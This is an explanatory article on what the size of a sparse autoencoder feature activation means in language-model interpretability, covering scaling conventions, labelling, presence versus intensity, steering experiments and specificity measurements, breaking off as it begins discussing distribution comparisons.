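# What the size of a sparse autoencoder feature activation means, and how pooling across tokens changes it

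## What is a feature activation, and what is it a measure of?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal state of a language model into parts that people can interpret. For every token of a text (a word or a piece of one), the SAE outputs a long list of numbers, one for each feature in a dictionary that it learned during training. Most of the numbers are zero and the rest are positive. The number for one feature at one token is called a feature activation. If a feature is labeled "anger", researchers often read an activation of 8 as more anger than an activation of 4, but whether that reading is correct depends first on what the activation measures.

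### Hidden states and neurons

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token, called the token's hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses for its experiments, a hidden state has 2,304 entries. These entries hold a lot of information about the token in its context. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) cites a decade of work in which researchers used simple linear formulas to recover a word's part of speech, or the noun a pronoun refers to, from such vectors.

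Looking at one neuron (one of the model's individual computing units) at a time mostly fails to show what a hidden state contains, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A large value on that neuron could mean any of the four. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. This works tolerably well as long as only a few of the concepts are active at once. If the hypothesis is right, it is more useful to read directions than neurons, and an SAE is a method for finding those directions.

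### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE has two halves. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, they are

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the hidden state x by a matrix of weights with one row per feature, adds one constant per feature (the bias b_enc), and applies a function σ that sets many of the results to zero. The resulting list f contains the feature activations. The second line is the decoder, which computes an approximation x̂ of the hidden state from f. Column i of W_dec is dᵢ, the decoder vector of feature i, which is a direction in the space of hidden states. The reconstruction is x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with one term fᵢdᵢ for each feature.

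Three choices of σ are common. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. JumpReLU replaces numbers below a positive threshold with zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Each feature has its own threshold, which is learned during training. TopK keeps the K largest numbers at a token and replaces the rest with zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied TopK to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

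Training pulls in two directions. The reconstruction should be close to the original hidden state, and few features should be active. A ReLU SAE typically minimises the sum

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where the first part is the squared reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, charges for the total size of the activations. (The charge also pushes activations below their proper values, a distortion known as shrinkage.) JumpReLU SAEs can pay for the number of active features instead, and TopK needs no penalty because K fixes that number directly. The constant λ sets the exchange rate. As Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, a high λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction, and a low one gives the reverse at some cost to interpretability.

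In practice, few features are active at any one token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, and on average fewer than 300 were active at a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Much smaller SAEs are now standard tools. Google's interpretability team released SAEs for every layer of its Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) audits SAEs from this release that have 16,384 features, of which 10 to 20 are active at a typical token.

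### A worked example

By construction, then, a feature activation is the coefficient on a decoder vector in the reconstruction of one hidden state at one token. A toy case shows what that amounts to. Let hidden states have two entries and the dictionary three features, with these decoder vectors and labels:

| Feature | Decoder vector | Activation at this token |
|---|---|---|
| customer complaints | (1, 0) | 2 |
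| profanity | (0, 1) | 0 |
| anger | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |

Suppose the hidden state at the word "furious" is (5.6, 2.9). The anger feature has encoder weights (0.5, 1) and bias −0.7, so the encoder computes 0.5 × 5.6 + 1 × 2.9 − 0.7 = 5. The same arithmetic with other weights gives 2 for complaints and −1.7 for profanity, which ReLU turns into 0. With a decoder bias of (0.5, −1), the reconstruction is

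(0.5, −1) + 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.5, 3.0)

which misses the true hidden state by 0.1 in each entry.

The anger feature's activation is 5, but the hidden state extends about 6.2 units from the decoder bias in the anger direction. The complaints vector also points partly towards anger, so its share of the reconstruction makes up the difference. The coefficients describe the hidden state jointly, and a different set could reconstruct it equally well. For example, 5 units of complaints and 4 of profanity also give (5.5, 3.0), with the anger feature at zero. The L1 penalty favours the version with anger because its activations sum to 7 rather than 9. The size of the anger activation at a token therefore depends on the hidden state, the other features in the dictionary, and how training penalises activations.

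### The unit of the number

Doubling the anger feature's decoder vector to (1.2, 1.6) and halving its activation to 2.5 leaves its contribution unchanged at 2.5 × (1.2, 1.6) = (3, 4). Halving the feature's encoder weights and bias makes the encoder produce 2.5. The same rescaling works for any positive factor c, because (f/c) × (cd) = fd. With JumpReLU, the threshold must also be divided by c. With TopK, all features need the same c, because rescaling one alone could change which features are in the top K.

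The reconstruction is the same whether the SAE assigns "furious" an anger activation of 5, 2.5 or 5,000, as long as the decoder vector is rescaled to compensate, so the unit of activation is a convention. The common choice, described in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026), is to hold every decoder vector at length one. An L1 penalty makes some such rule necessary. In the toy case, halving the anger activation and doubling its decoder vector cuts the sum of activations from 7 to 4.5 without changing the reconstruction. Repeating this for every feature would bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without making anything sparser. *Aligned Training* (2026) lists two remedies. One is the fixed length, which Bricken and colleagues imposed throughout training. The other multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector. Templeton and colleagues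 used the second remedy and defined a feature activation as this product, which in the example is 5 under either scaling (2.5 × 2 or 5 × 1). A researcher can also rescale after training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes normalising the decoder and adjusting the encoder to compensate, so that the SAE's output stays the same.

Even with the decoder vectors fixed, the size of an activation depends on how the hidden states are scaled. Templeton and colleagues multiplied all hidden states by one constant, chosen so that their average squared length equals the number of entries. In a model with 2,304 entries, this gives a typical length of 48. Gao and colleagues rescaled each hidden state separately to length one. In this model, the same proportion of a typical hidden state along the same direction would therefore give an activation 48 times larger under the first rule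 than under the second. The second rule also removes differences in length between tokens, which the first preserves. An activation of 3 is therefore comparable between two published SAEs only if their conventions match. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) accordingly ask that comparisons between SAEs record how the decoder was normalised.

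*PhysSAE* (2026), which applies the method to a neural network for physics equations, concludes that when decoder vectors have length one, a larger activation means a stronger presence of the direction. Within a single SAE, that is a fair statement about the reconstruction, but it doesn't show that the concept in the feature's label is also more strongly present.

### Where labels come from

Training produces numbered features without names. Researchers name them later, nearly always by showing another language model some texts on which a feature was active and asking what the texts have in common. The answer is typically 10 to 20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

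Bricken and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 2 up to 49 examples per feature. Ten came from the top of the feature's activation range and two from each of twelve lower intervals; the others were random texts and texts where the same tokens occurred in different contexts. They first rounded all activations to a scale from 0 to 9, so the labelling model was not given values in the original unit. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open pipeline that gives the labelling model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. One example in its instructions is the phrase "over the moon", with a 5 on "over", a 6 on "the" and a 9 on "moon", labelled "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." This label does not distinguish a 5 from a 9, and the increase within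 a single idiom can hardly be an increase in positive sentiment.

Other labelling procedures use the size even less. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes labelling a feature from ten random phrases that activate it and ten that do not. Tests of the labels tend to ignore the scale too. Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a binary classifier, testing whether a model can use it to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that leave it at zero. Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to predict activation levels from the label, but they scored the predictions by correlation, which does not change if every activation doubles. A label can pass all of these tests and still contain no information about how much anger an activation of 5 stands for, or whether going from 2 to 4 represents the same increase in anger as going from 4 to 6.

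The choice of examples also affects the label. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues got the label "the concept of a buffer" from the strongest examples alone, and it was 74% accurate in telling active from inactive texts. Examples from the whole range gave a looser label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it was 93% accurate. For another feature, the strongest examples gave a clear label about food and leftovers that was 89% accurate, while examples from the whole range gave a vague one about prepositions and articles that was 54% accurate, little better than chance. A label can fit one part of a feature's range and misdescribe another, which makes it hard to read the range as a scale. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature description as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour, which seems right.

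### Presence and intensity

A text can score higher on "anger" because anger is present at all or because the text expresses it more strongly. These are presence and intensity. A mildly annoyed review and a furious one both contain anger, but the furious one has more intensity. Researchers who study emotion in text routinely separate the two, and some teams in *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), an emotion detection competition, name intensity prediction as an additional task in their paper titles. Many concepts have no obvious intensity. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. A sentence either refers to the bridge or does not, so if the activation is twice as high in one sentence as in another, it is unclear what there is twice as much of.

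Researchers tend to describe features in terms of whether a concept is present. Peng and colleagues define a concept as a characteristic that "may or may not be present" in an input, and an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. By that definition, a feature could be perfectly interpretable even if the difference between activations of 4 and 8 meant nothing. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which presents a statistical framework for turning texts into data, reports that magnitude "is thought to correspond to some notion of intensity of activation" but calls it poorly understood. By default, the framework records only whether a concept is present.

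A review of 300 tokens has 300 activations for the anger feature but only one star rating. To compare the feature with the rating, the researcher has to pool the activations, which means combining them into one number, such as their maximum or average.

SAE training uses no human judgements of intensity. The loss contains the reconstruction error and, in most designs, a sparsity penalty, but no term rewards a higher activation on the furious review than on the annoyed one. Gao and colleagues point out that low reconstruction error and high sparsity can guarantee little. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every hidden state perfectly with a single active feature, by having a direction for each, and it would reveal no structure. If its decoder vectors had length one, that activation would equal the distance of the hidden state from the decoder bias, whatever the text was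 about. Real SAEs are far from this extreme. But for their activations to follow intensity, the language model would have to store stronger anger as a longer step in the same direction, and the encoder would have to measure that step well. The training objective requires neither, so whether activations track what a human reader would call more anger is an empirical question.

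## Why might a larger activation mean more of the concept, and what else could it mean?

In a short note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah gave a theoretical reason to expect a feature's activation to grow with the intensity of the concept. He was clarifying what researchers mean when they call a representation linear. His team's earlier definition had combined the claim that every feature is a single direction with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah thought the second claim mattered more, and he split it into two properties. The first is composition as addition, which means that a network represents two concepts at once by adding their vectors. The second is intensity as scaling, which means that it represents more of a concept by multiplying the concept's vector by a larger number.

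### Addition and scaling

Suppose hidden states have two entries, anger has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and restaurants have the vector (0.8, −0.6). A mildly annoyed restaurant review contains 2 units of anger and a furious one contains 5. Both contain 3 units of restaurants:

annoyed: 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 3 × (0.8, −0.6) = (3.6, −0.2)

furious: 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 3 × (0.8, −0.6) = (5.4, 2.2)

Multiplying the entries of either hidden state by 0.6 and 0.8 and adding the results gives the amount of anger, which is 2 for the annoyed review and 5 for the furious one. The restaurant part contributes zero because its vector is at right angles to the anger vector. An SAE whose encoder did this calculation would have an anger feature with activations of 2 and 5, and the larger number would mean more anger.

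Under superposition, the concept vectors cannot all be at right angles, so a linear reading of one concept's intensity picks up some noise from the others. Olah considered adding a third criterion to his definition, that a linear function should recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but he was unsure how to formalise it or whether it belonged there. He was "not at all confident" that any of the definitions would last, and his team asked readers to treat the collection like a colleague's preliminary thoughts at a lab meeting.

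Even if both properties hold exactly, "intensity" is the amount of whatever the network's feature represents, which may not be the concept in the label. If the direction represents "this reviewer is probably angry", then an activation of 5 means a more certain judgement than an activation of 2, and the arithmetic above stays the same. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, start from the same weighted sum of vectors and describe the coefficient as a feature's weight, "or sometimes just presence or absence".

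Composition as addition is easier to test, and SAE features don't follow it well. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested it with sentences like "This is a shovel", adding up to five compatible adjectives before the noun. A yellow shovel is no less a shovel, so if composition were addition, the features active at "shovel" should stay active and new ones for "yellow" should join them. In 200 sequences, changes in the set of active features matched human judgements of conceptual change poorly, and some of the noun's original features switched off. (In a TopK SAE this is unavoidable, because a new feature can enter the top K only by displacing another.) The experiment recorded which features were active, not how strongly, but a feature that switches off has dropped from a positive activation to zero, so some activations fell even though the object was no less a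 shovel.

### Five readings of one number

Templeton and colleagues met the problem of interpretation when they found that weak activations fitted a feature's label less well than strong ones. They suggested that the model might use the size of an activation to represent its confidence that the concept is present. Alternatively, a feature might be most active on central examples and only weakly active on related ideas, as their Golden Gate Bridge feature was on other San Francisco landmarks. Adding these to the usual reading, and to two that follow from how SAEs and hidden states work, the size of an activation on a feature labelled "hot" could reflect:

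- the degree of the property, or how hot something is
- the model's confidence, or how probable it is that something is hot
- typicality, or how good an example of a hot thing it is
- contribution, or how much of the hidden state the feature accounts for, whatever the reason
- position in a continuous family of meanings, or how close the temperature is to the one the feature responds to most

Contribution is true by construction. The others are hypotheses about why the activation has the size it has, and they make different predictions for the same five phrases:

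| Reading | "lukewarm" | "hot" | "scalding" | "possibly hot" | "a heat pump" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | low | medium | high | medium | zero |
| Confidence | low | high | high | medium | low |
| Typicality | low | high | medium | medium | low |
| Position | low | high | low | high | zero |

Under all four readings, "lukewarm" should activate the feature less than "hot", so the obvious first check, comparing weak and strong examples, does little to distinguish them. "Scalding" is a more useful test because only degree predicts a clear rise from "hot". Under confidence, the two activations should be about equal, since both words leave no doubt that something is hot. Under typicality or position, the activation should fall, and under position another feature should rise to cover the higher temperature. "Possibly hot" tests for confidence because the hedge changes the probability that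 something is hot but not the temperature described.

The phrase "a heat pump" can test whether activation size reflects anything beyond the feature's contribution to the hidden state. The phrase doesn't describe anything as hot, but predicting "pump" depends on the word "heat", so the hidden state at "heat" may have a large component in the heat direction. A high activation there would correctly reflect that component, even though it would be a poor measure of temperature.

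In ordinary text, the degree of a concept is rarely easy to separate from confidence that it is present. A furious review usually contains more anger than an annoyed one and also leaves less doubt that its writer is angry. If activations rise with human ratings of anger, either degree or confidence could explain it. Distinguishing them requires texts where one is high and the other is low, such as a plain statement of mild irritation or an ambiguous hint of rage.

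### Confidence and typicality

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, proved a theorem that favours the confidence reading. They treat text as the product of hidden variables such as topic, tense and sentiment, each with a limited set of possible values. Under certain conditions, the vector f(x) from which a model predicts the next token after a text x is approximately

f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁ | x), log p(z₂ | x), …] + b

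where log p(z₁ | x) stands for the logarithms of the probabilities of the first variable's possible values, given the text. A is a matrix that mixes these numbers and b is a constant. In this picture the vector moves along a concept's direction as the text makes the concept more or less probable.

Suppose a feature's activation tracked the log-odds of anger, the natural logarithm of the probability of anger divided by the probability of no anger. The activation would be 2.2 when the model was 90% sure the text was angry and 4.6 when it was 99% sure. It would roughly double as the model became more confident, even if the text were no angrier.

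The theorem is a limited guide to SAEs. One of its conditions is that the text leaves almost no uncertainty about the hidden variables, so it is weak support for reading an activation as a measure of uncertainty. The variables are also discrete, so mild and extreme anger would have to be separate values, each with its own probability. Liu and colleagues do not think that ordinary SAEs recover the log-probabilities cleanly, because a log-probability of zero means that the concept is certainly present, while an SAE activation of zero means that the feature is off. They therefore designed a different autoencoder that imposes sparsity on the probabilities themselves.

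*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) provides more direct evidence, using text for which the right probabilities are known. The text depends on a hidden variable with eight possible values, and the experimenters could calculate how probable an ideal observer would consider each value at each token. They fitted a linear formula to a trained model's hidden states on 4,000 documents and tested it on 1,000 more. The formula recovered the probabilities, although the model's were noisier than the ideal observer's.

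*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends the idea to groups of SAE features, where the shape of interest is a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions). Each corner stands for one possible state, and a point's position between the corners gives the probability of each state. Nobody has labelled the underlying states in natural text, so it is hard to confirm that these positions are probabilities. The planted-variable result shows that a model's hidden states can contain graded confidence that can be recovered with a linear formula, but it doesn't show that a feature labelled "anger" measures confidence.

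There is less evidence on typicality, and most of it is negative. Bolik and colleagues used human ratings of how representative each member of a category is. For example, a robin is rated a better example of a bird than a penguin is. They measured how much the features active for each member overlapped with those active for the category's name. For most categories, the correlation with the human ranking was close to zero. This experiment again tested which features fire, not how strongly. A single "bird" feature could still be more active on robins than on penguins, but the experiment gives no reason to expect it.

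### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some families of concepts have an order or shape that a single direction cannot represent. Language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a smooth curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) traces these shapes to word statistics. How often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, and the paper proves that this regularity produces the geometry in word-embedding models, which give each word one fixed vector. The shape persists even after every sentence containing two months is removed.

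Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold, or a multidimensional feature. Olah's definition of linearity allows for them. A ray runs from zero through each point on the curve. Moving outward along a ray changes how intense the meaning is, and turning towards another ray changes the meaning itself. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that it represents the days of the week as one continuous feature instead of seven separate ones. No ray is special, so the curve contains infinitely many possible one-dimensional features.

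An SAE has only a finite number of features to cover a continuous range of meanings. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) illustrates this with SAEs of 4, 8 and 24 features trained on points around a circle, where each feature fires on one arc. Suppose a feature points at angle zero on a circle of radius 1 and has a bias of −0.7. At angle θ, its activation is cos θ − 0.7 wherever that is positive. The activation is 0.30 at the centre of the arc, 0.17 at 30 degrees, and zero beyond about 46 degrees. All these points have the same length, so they have the same intensity on Olah's definition, and the activation varies only because the meaning does. But a hidden state at 30 degrees that is 15% longer also gives 0.30, so you can't tell a perfect match from a slightly stronger version of a neighbouring meaning using this feature's activation alone.

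Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found the same pattern in a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five kinds of SAE on one of its layers and plotted the activations of the most active features against the year mentioned in a text. Each activation rose and fell smoothly over a limited range of years. Most of the SAEs had some features that peaked at years ending in a particular digit and others that indicated the decade. Neuroscientists call such plots tuning curves, which they use to show that a neuron responds most to one value of a stimulus and less to nearby values. A lower activation on one of these features means that the year in the text is further from a year at which the feature peaks.

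An SAE could represent a manifold with a small, fixed group of features that serve as its coordinates. Bhalla and colleagues found that the SAEs they studied instead spread each manifold over many partly redundant features with overlapping ranges. Even with a small, fixed group, each activation would be only one coordinate and would have to be interpreted together with the others.

One of the curved families was temperature. The model also appears to use the curve, because moving the hidden state step by step between two points on it smoothly changed the model's descriptions of temperature. If a model stores degrees of heat as positions on a curve, "lukewarm" and "scalding" will activate different features, and the activation of any one feature will rise and then fall as the temperature goes up. The degree of heat could then be read from the hidden state but not from the size of any single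 activation. Anger could work the same way, with separate features for irritation and fury, though this experiment did not test that.

Only some concepts are curved. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) used a type of autoencoder that can represent curved shapes directly. The first digits of years lay on a circle, and different senses of "new" formed a triangle, but subordinating conjunctions and the negation of verbs looked like ordinary linear concepts. The position reading therefore has to be checked for each feature.

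A network can also use a vector's length to encode something other than how strongly a concept is present. Csordás and colleagues proposed in 2024 that recurrent networks, which update a single state as each input arrives, store an item's identity as a direction and its place in the sequence as a length. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small network trained to repeat 30,000 English words. Each successive speech sound made a smaller change to the network's state, so the "m" in "mug" left a longer vector than the "m" in "gum", although the sound is the same. The direction also rotated with position, and edits to the state that accounted for both length and rotation changed the network's output more reliably than edits based on length alone. Transformers, the models on which researchers usually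 train SAEs, receive information about position separately, so they have less need for this scheme.

### What steering can and cannot show

Steering experiments provide the most vivid evidence for reading activations as amounts. In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of some direction to the hidden states, or fixes a feature's activation at a chosen value, and observes what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, and Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. When they set a transit infrastructure feature to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. If more of the direction produces more of the concept, the activation may measure how much of the concept is present.

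*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) examines how the effect of steering depends on its strength. They steered with the difference between a model's average hidden states on texts with and without a concept, which is simpler than using an SAE. In their simplified model, the total probability of the concept's words rises along an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger. Most individual words become more likely at first, then less likely as a few words take over. With a real transformer, very strong steering makes the output independent of the prompt. Experiments on eleven language models, with concepts such as joy, depression and evil, mostly matched these predictions.

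For each strength, they sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts and asked another language model whether the concept was present in each completion, yes or no. The rising curve therefore shows that more of the completions contained joy at higher strengths, but not whether any of them was more joyful, so it doesn't support the degree reading.

In experiments that score how strongly a trait comes across, expression rises with steering strength and then falls. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), it peaked at low to moderate strengths, while coherence fell throughout. Only a minority of traits, mostly to do with formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also reports a rise followed by a fall, after controlling for effects not specific to the concept. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes the same limit for SAE features. Beyond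 a certain strength, which differs between models and methods, general damage to the output outweighs the intended effect. Steering strength can therefore track a concept's intensity over only part of its range, at best.

The effect of steering also changes with strength in different ways for different directions. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports this for five behavioural traits. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew steadily with strength until the output abruptly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, moderate steering made performance worse and strong steering shifted the model to a different pattern of behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the model's tendency to ask the user, without replacing it with another behaviour. How well a direction tracked a trait did not predict how well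 steering with it controlled that trait. The fit was better for risk calibration than for deference (R² of 0.80 against 0.74, where 1 is perfect), yet steering worked for deference and failed for risk calibration.

*WriteSAE* (2026) reports a similar failure in an SAE for recurrent networks. Amplifying features that fire at sentence boundaries to five times their normal level cut the number of line breaks by a third, but at ten times the number moved back towards its original level. Amplifying ten features that were more active on proper nouns left the rate of capitalised words unchanged, at about 8.6%. Those features evidently responded to proper nouns in the text the model read, but amplifying them didn't make the model write more proper nouns.

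Wattenberg and Viégas had suggested how such a gap could arise. A network might keep one vector for the toxicity of the current word and another for the toxicity of the previous word. A detector built on the previous word's vector could predict toxic text well, even if the next word depended mainly on the current word's vector. Changing the previous word's vector would then have little effect on the output. The success or failure of a steering experiment therefore doesn't show whether an activation is a good measure of the concept.

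This problem remains if the effect of steering is measured with the same kind of number. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) has a model reread the steered text without steering, and measures the effect as how far the model's hidden states then lie along the concept's direction. By this measure, steering moved 48 of 53 mathematical concepts the right way in a 32-billion-parameter model and 36 in a 7-billion-parameter one. But in the smaller model, the steered concept's name appeared at most 0.01 times per 100 words with or without steering, so steering had changed the text in some way other than making it name the concept more often.

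Bhalla and colleagues point out that if a feature covers one patch of a curve, increasing its activation moves the hidden state straight outward and off the curve. To change the temperature in a text, for example, the hidden state would have to move along the curve towards other features. They offer this as one reason why steering with single SAE features is often brittle.

Even a perfectly smooth response to steering would not show that activation size represents intensity, because the same response would be expected if it represented confidence. If a larger activation along the anger direction means that the model assigns a higher probability to the text being angry, then increasing the activation raises that probability, and the model will write an angrier continuation. Steering shows how the rest of the network responds when someone sets the activation to a chosen size. Explaining why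 the activation differs between two ordinary reviews requires texts whose intensity is known independently of the model.

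## Do activations rise and fall with the strength of the concept?

Researchers have tested this in two ways. The first is to collect tokens on which a feature reaches a certain activation level and check what the text contains there. The second is to take passages with more or less of a concept and check how strongly the feature activates. The results can be very different. For example, every passage where an anger feature activates above 5 could be angry, even if the feature stays at zero on most angry passages.

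Researchers can take text where a feature is active and check how often the concept is present, which measures the feature's specificity. They can also take text that contains the concept and check how often the feature is active, which measures its sensitivity. (Statisticians call these precision and recall, and use "specificity" for something else.) Both measures treat the concept as either present or absent. Testing whether activations track intensity requires comparing texts that all contain the concept but to different degrees, and the best-known experiments don't do this.

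### What the text contains at each activation level

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues measured specificity for a few features that respond to easily recognised kinds of text, such as Arabic script and DNA sequences. Their language model had a single layer, and their SAE had 4,096 features. For each token s they estimated

log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

which is positive if the token is more common in Arabic script than in the dataset as a whole. They then broke down the tokens at each activation level by this score.

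Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where the activation is above 5. For this feature, a larger activation means a higher probability that the script is present. It can't mean that a character is more Arabic, because a character either belongs to the script or doesn't.

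This can happen even if the model isn't representing its own confidence. Suppose the feature has an activation near 6 on every Arabic token and stray activations near 1 on some other tokens. The share of tokens in Arabic script would rise with the activation in the same way, but you could infer from the size only which of the two groups a token probably came from.

The percentages also depend on the corpus. Going from 0.13% to 25% multiplies the odds of Arabic script by 256, from about 1:768 to 1:3. If Arabic script made up 10% of another corpus, and the feature responded to each kind of token as before, the same weak activation would fall on Arabic script about 97% of the time. Specificity measured on general web text can therefore be far lower than in a corpus where the concept is common, and higher than in one where it is rare.

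Bricken and colleagues also correlated the activations with their likelihood scores and found correlations of 0.8 for DNA, 0.74 for Arabic script, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. They thought the correlations were imperfect partly because of errors in the scores. The base64 score also picks up hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature, and the DNA score misses sequences with spaces, such as "TGG AGT", on which the feature correctly fires. Errors like these can lower the correlation even when a feature is specific to its concept.

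For DNA, a high correlation is evidence about the concept's presence rather than its strength, because the likelihood score was first reduced to a yes or no. A feature with the same activation on every DNA token and zero everywhere else would have had a perfect correlation of 1.

For concepts without a convenient likelihood score, a member of the team judged how well examples fitted a single interpretation, without being told which items were features and which were neurons. The examples came from 11 equal intervals of each activation range, from zero to the maximum, and he scored 412 intervals. Examples from higher intervals fitted better. The team suggested that weaker activations might fit less well because a learned feature points at a slight angle to the direction it ought to match.

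Such an error would appear mostly at low activations. For example, suppose the encoder of an anger feature picks up 95% of the anger in a hidden state and, by mistake, 30% of the legal language. A contract with 5 units of legal language and no anger gets an activation of 1.5, about the same as a review with 1.6 units of anger. An activation of 8 almost certainly comes from anger, because it would take about 27 units of legal language alone to produce it.

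Abstract concepts need a judge that understands the text. Templeton and colleagues took roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features from Claude 3 Sonnet and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the feature's description matched the text on a four-point scale:

- 0: the description is irrelevant throughout the context
- 1: it is related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the active token
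- 2: it is loosely related to the active text, or related to the context nearby
- 3: it cleanly identifies the active text

For all four features, strong activations got high ratings, and ratings fell as activations weakened. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones were also on references to similar bridges and other monuments. A feature for transit infrastructure activated weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. These four features are not a fair sample of the dictionary, because the team picked them for their straightforward interpretations.

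This scale measures how well a label fits a text, not how much of the concept the text contains. A passing mention of the bridge and a long description of it can both score 3. Texts rated 2 or 1 are usually about something else, such as another bridge. A weak activation of this feature therefore tends to mean that the text is about something related to the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than that it mentions the bridge only briefly.

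Besides confidence and typicality, Templeton and colleagues listed some less interesting explanations for the decline. The SAE might separate features imperfectly, other features might interfere because they are not quite at right angles to this one, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at low activations. We can't use the ratings to distinguish between these explanations.

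### Can weak activations be ignored?

Templeton and colleagues were not too concerned about low ratings for very weak activations. They had observed that zeroing activations below a threshold can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error, and they argued that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. That argument is strong for the one-layer model of 2023, because a feature's effect on the output is proportional to its activation, apart from one rescaling step. Bricken and colleagues thought the claim was plausible for models with many layers but had no conclusive argument for it.

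In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post from June 2024, Robert Aizi objected that naming the feature "Golden Gate Bridge" gives a false sense of security, and compared it to naming water "the drowning liquid". From the published graph, he estimated that the label fits less than 10% of the feature's activations. At the median nonzero activation, the text is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own ratings.

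Aizi thought the problem mattered only for some uses. Setting a feature to ten times its maximum works well even if its weak activations are unreliable. But an alarm that shuts down an AI system whenever a "code error" feature fires would go off constantly, and raising the threshold would make it miss some real errors.

One of Aizi's co-authors replied that the size of an activation should count. Instead of the share of active tokens that are about the bridge, he suggested the share of total activation that falls on the bridge. The two can differ a lot. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens. On 900 of them its activation is 1, and 10% of these are about the bridge. On the other 100 its activation is 10, and all of these are about the bridge. Then:

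share of tokens: (90 + 100) / 1,000 = 19%

share of activation: (90 × 1 + 100 × 10) / (900 × 1 + 100 × 10) = 57%

Bricken and colleagues had plotted the same kind of weighted distribution for their Arabic feature, and most of its total activation fell on Arabic script. The reply also conceded to Aizi that removing small activations harms the model's predictions, though less than removing large ones, so the model probably uses the weak activations for something. Aizi then suggested interpreting features as if they only switched on at about half their maximum activation.

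Weighting activations by size makes sense when the aim is to explain what the model computes. Aizi's count is more relevant to someone who uses activations as data about texts, because a text with a weak activation is still one row in the dataset. If weak activations are the most common kind, many of the non-zero values will come from texts that don't contain the concept.

### Comparing whole distributions

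*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares the full distribution of a feature's activations across kinds of text. It uses five datasets whose items fall into categories, such as world, sports, business or science news. For each feature, it scores how little the activations in one category overlap with those in the others, from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they never overlap.

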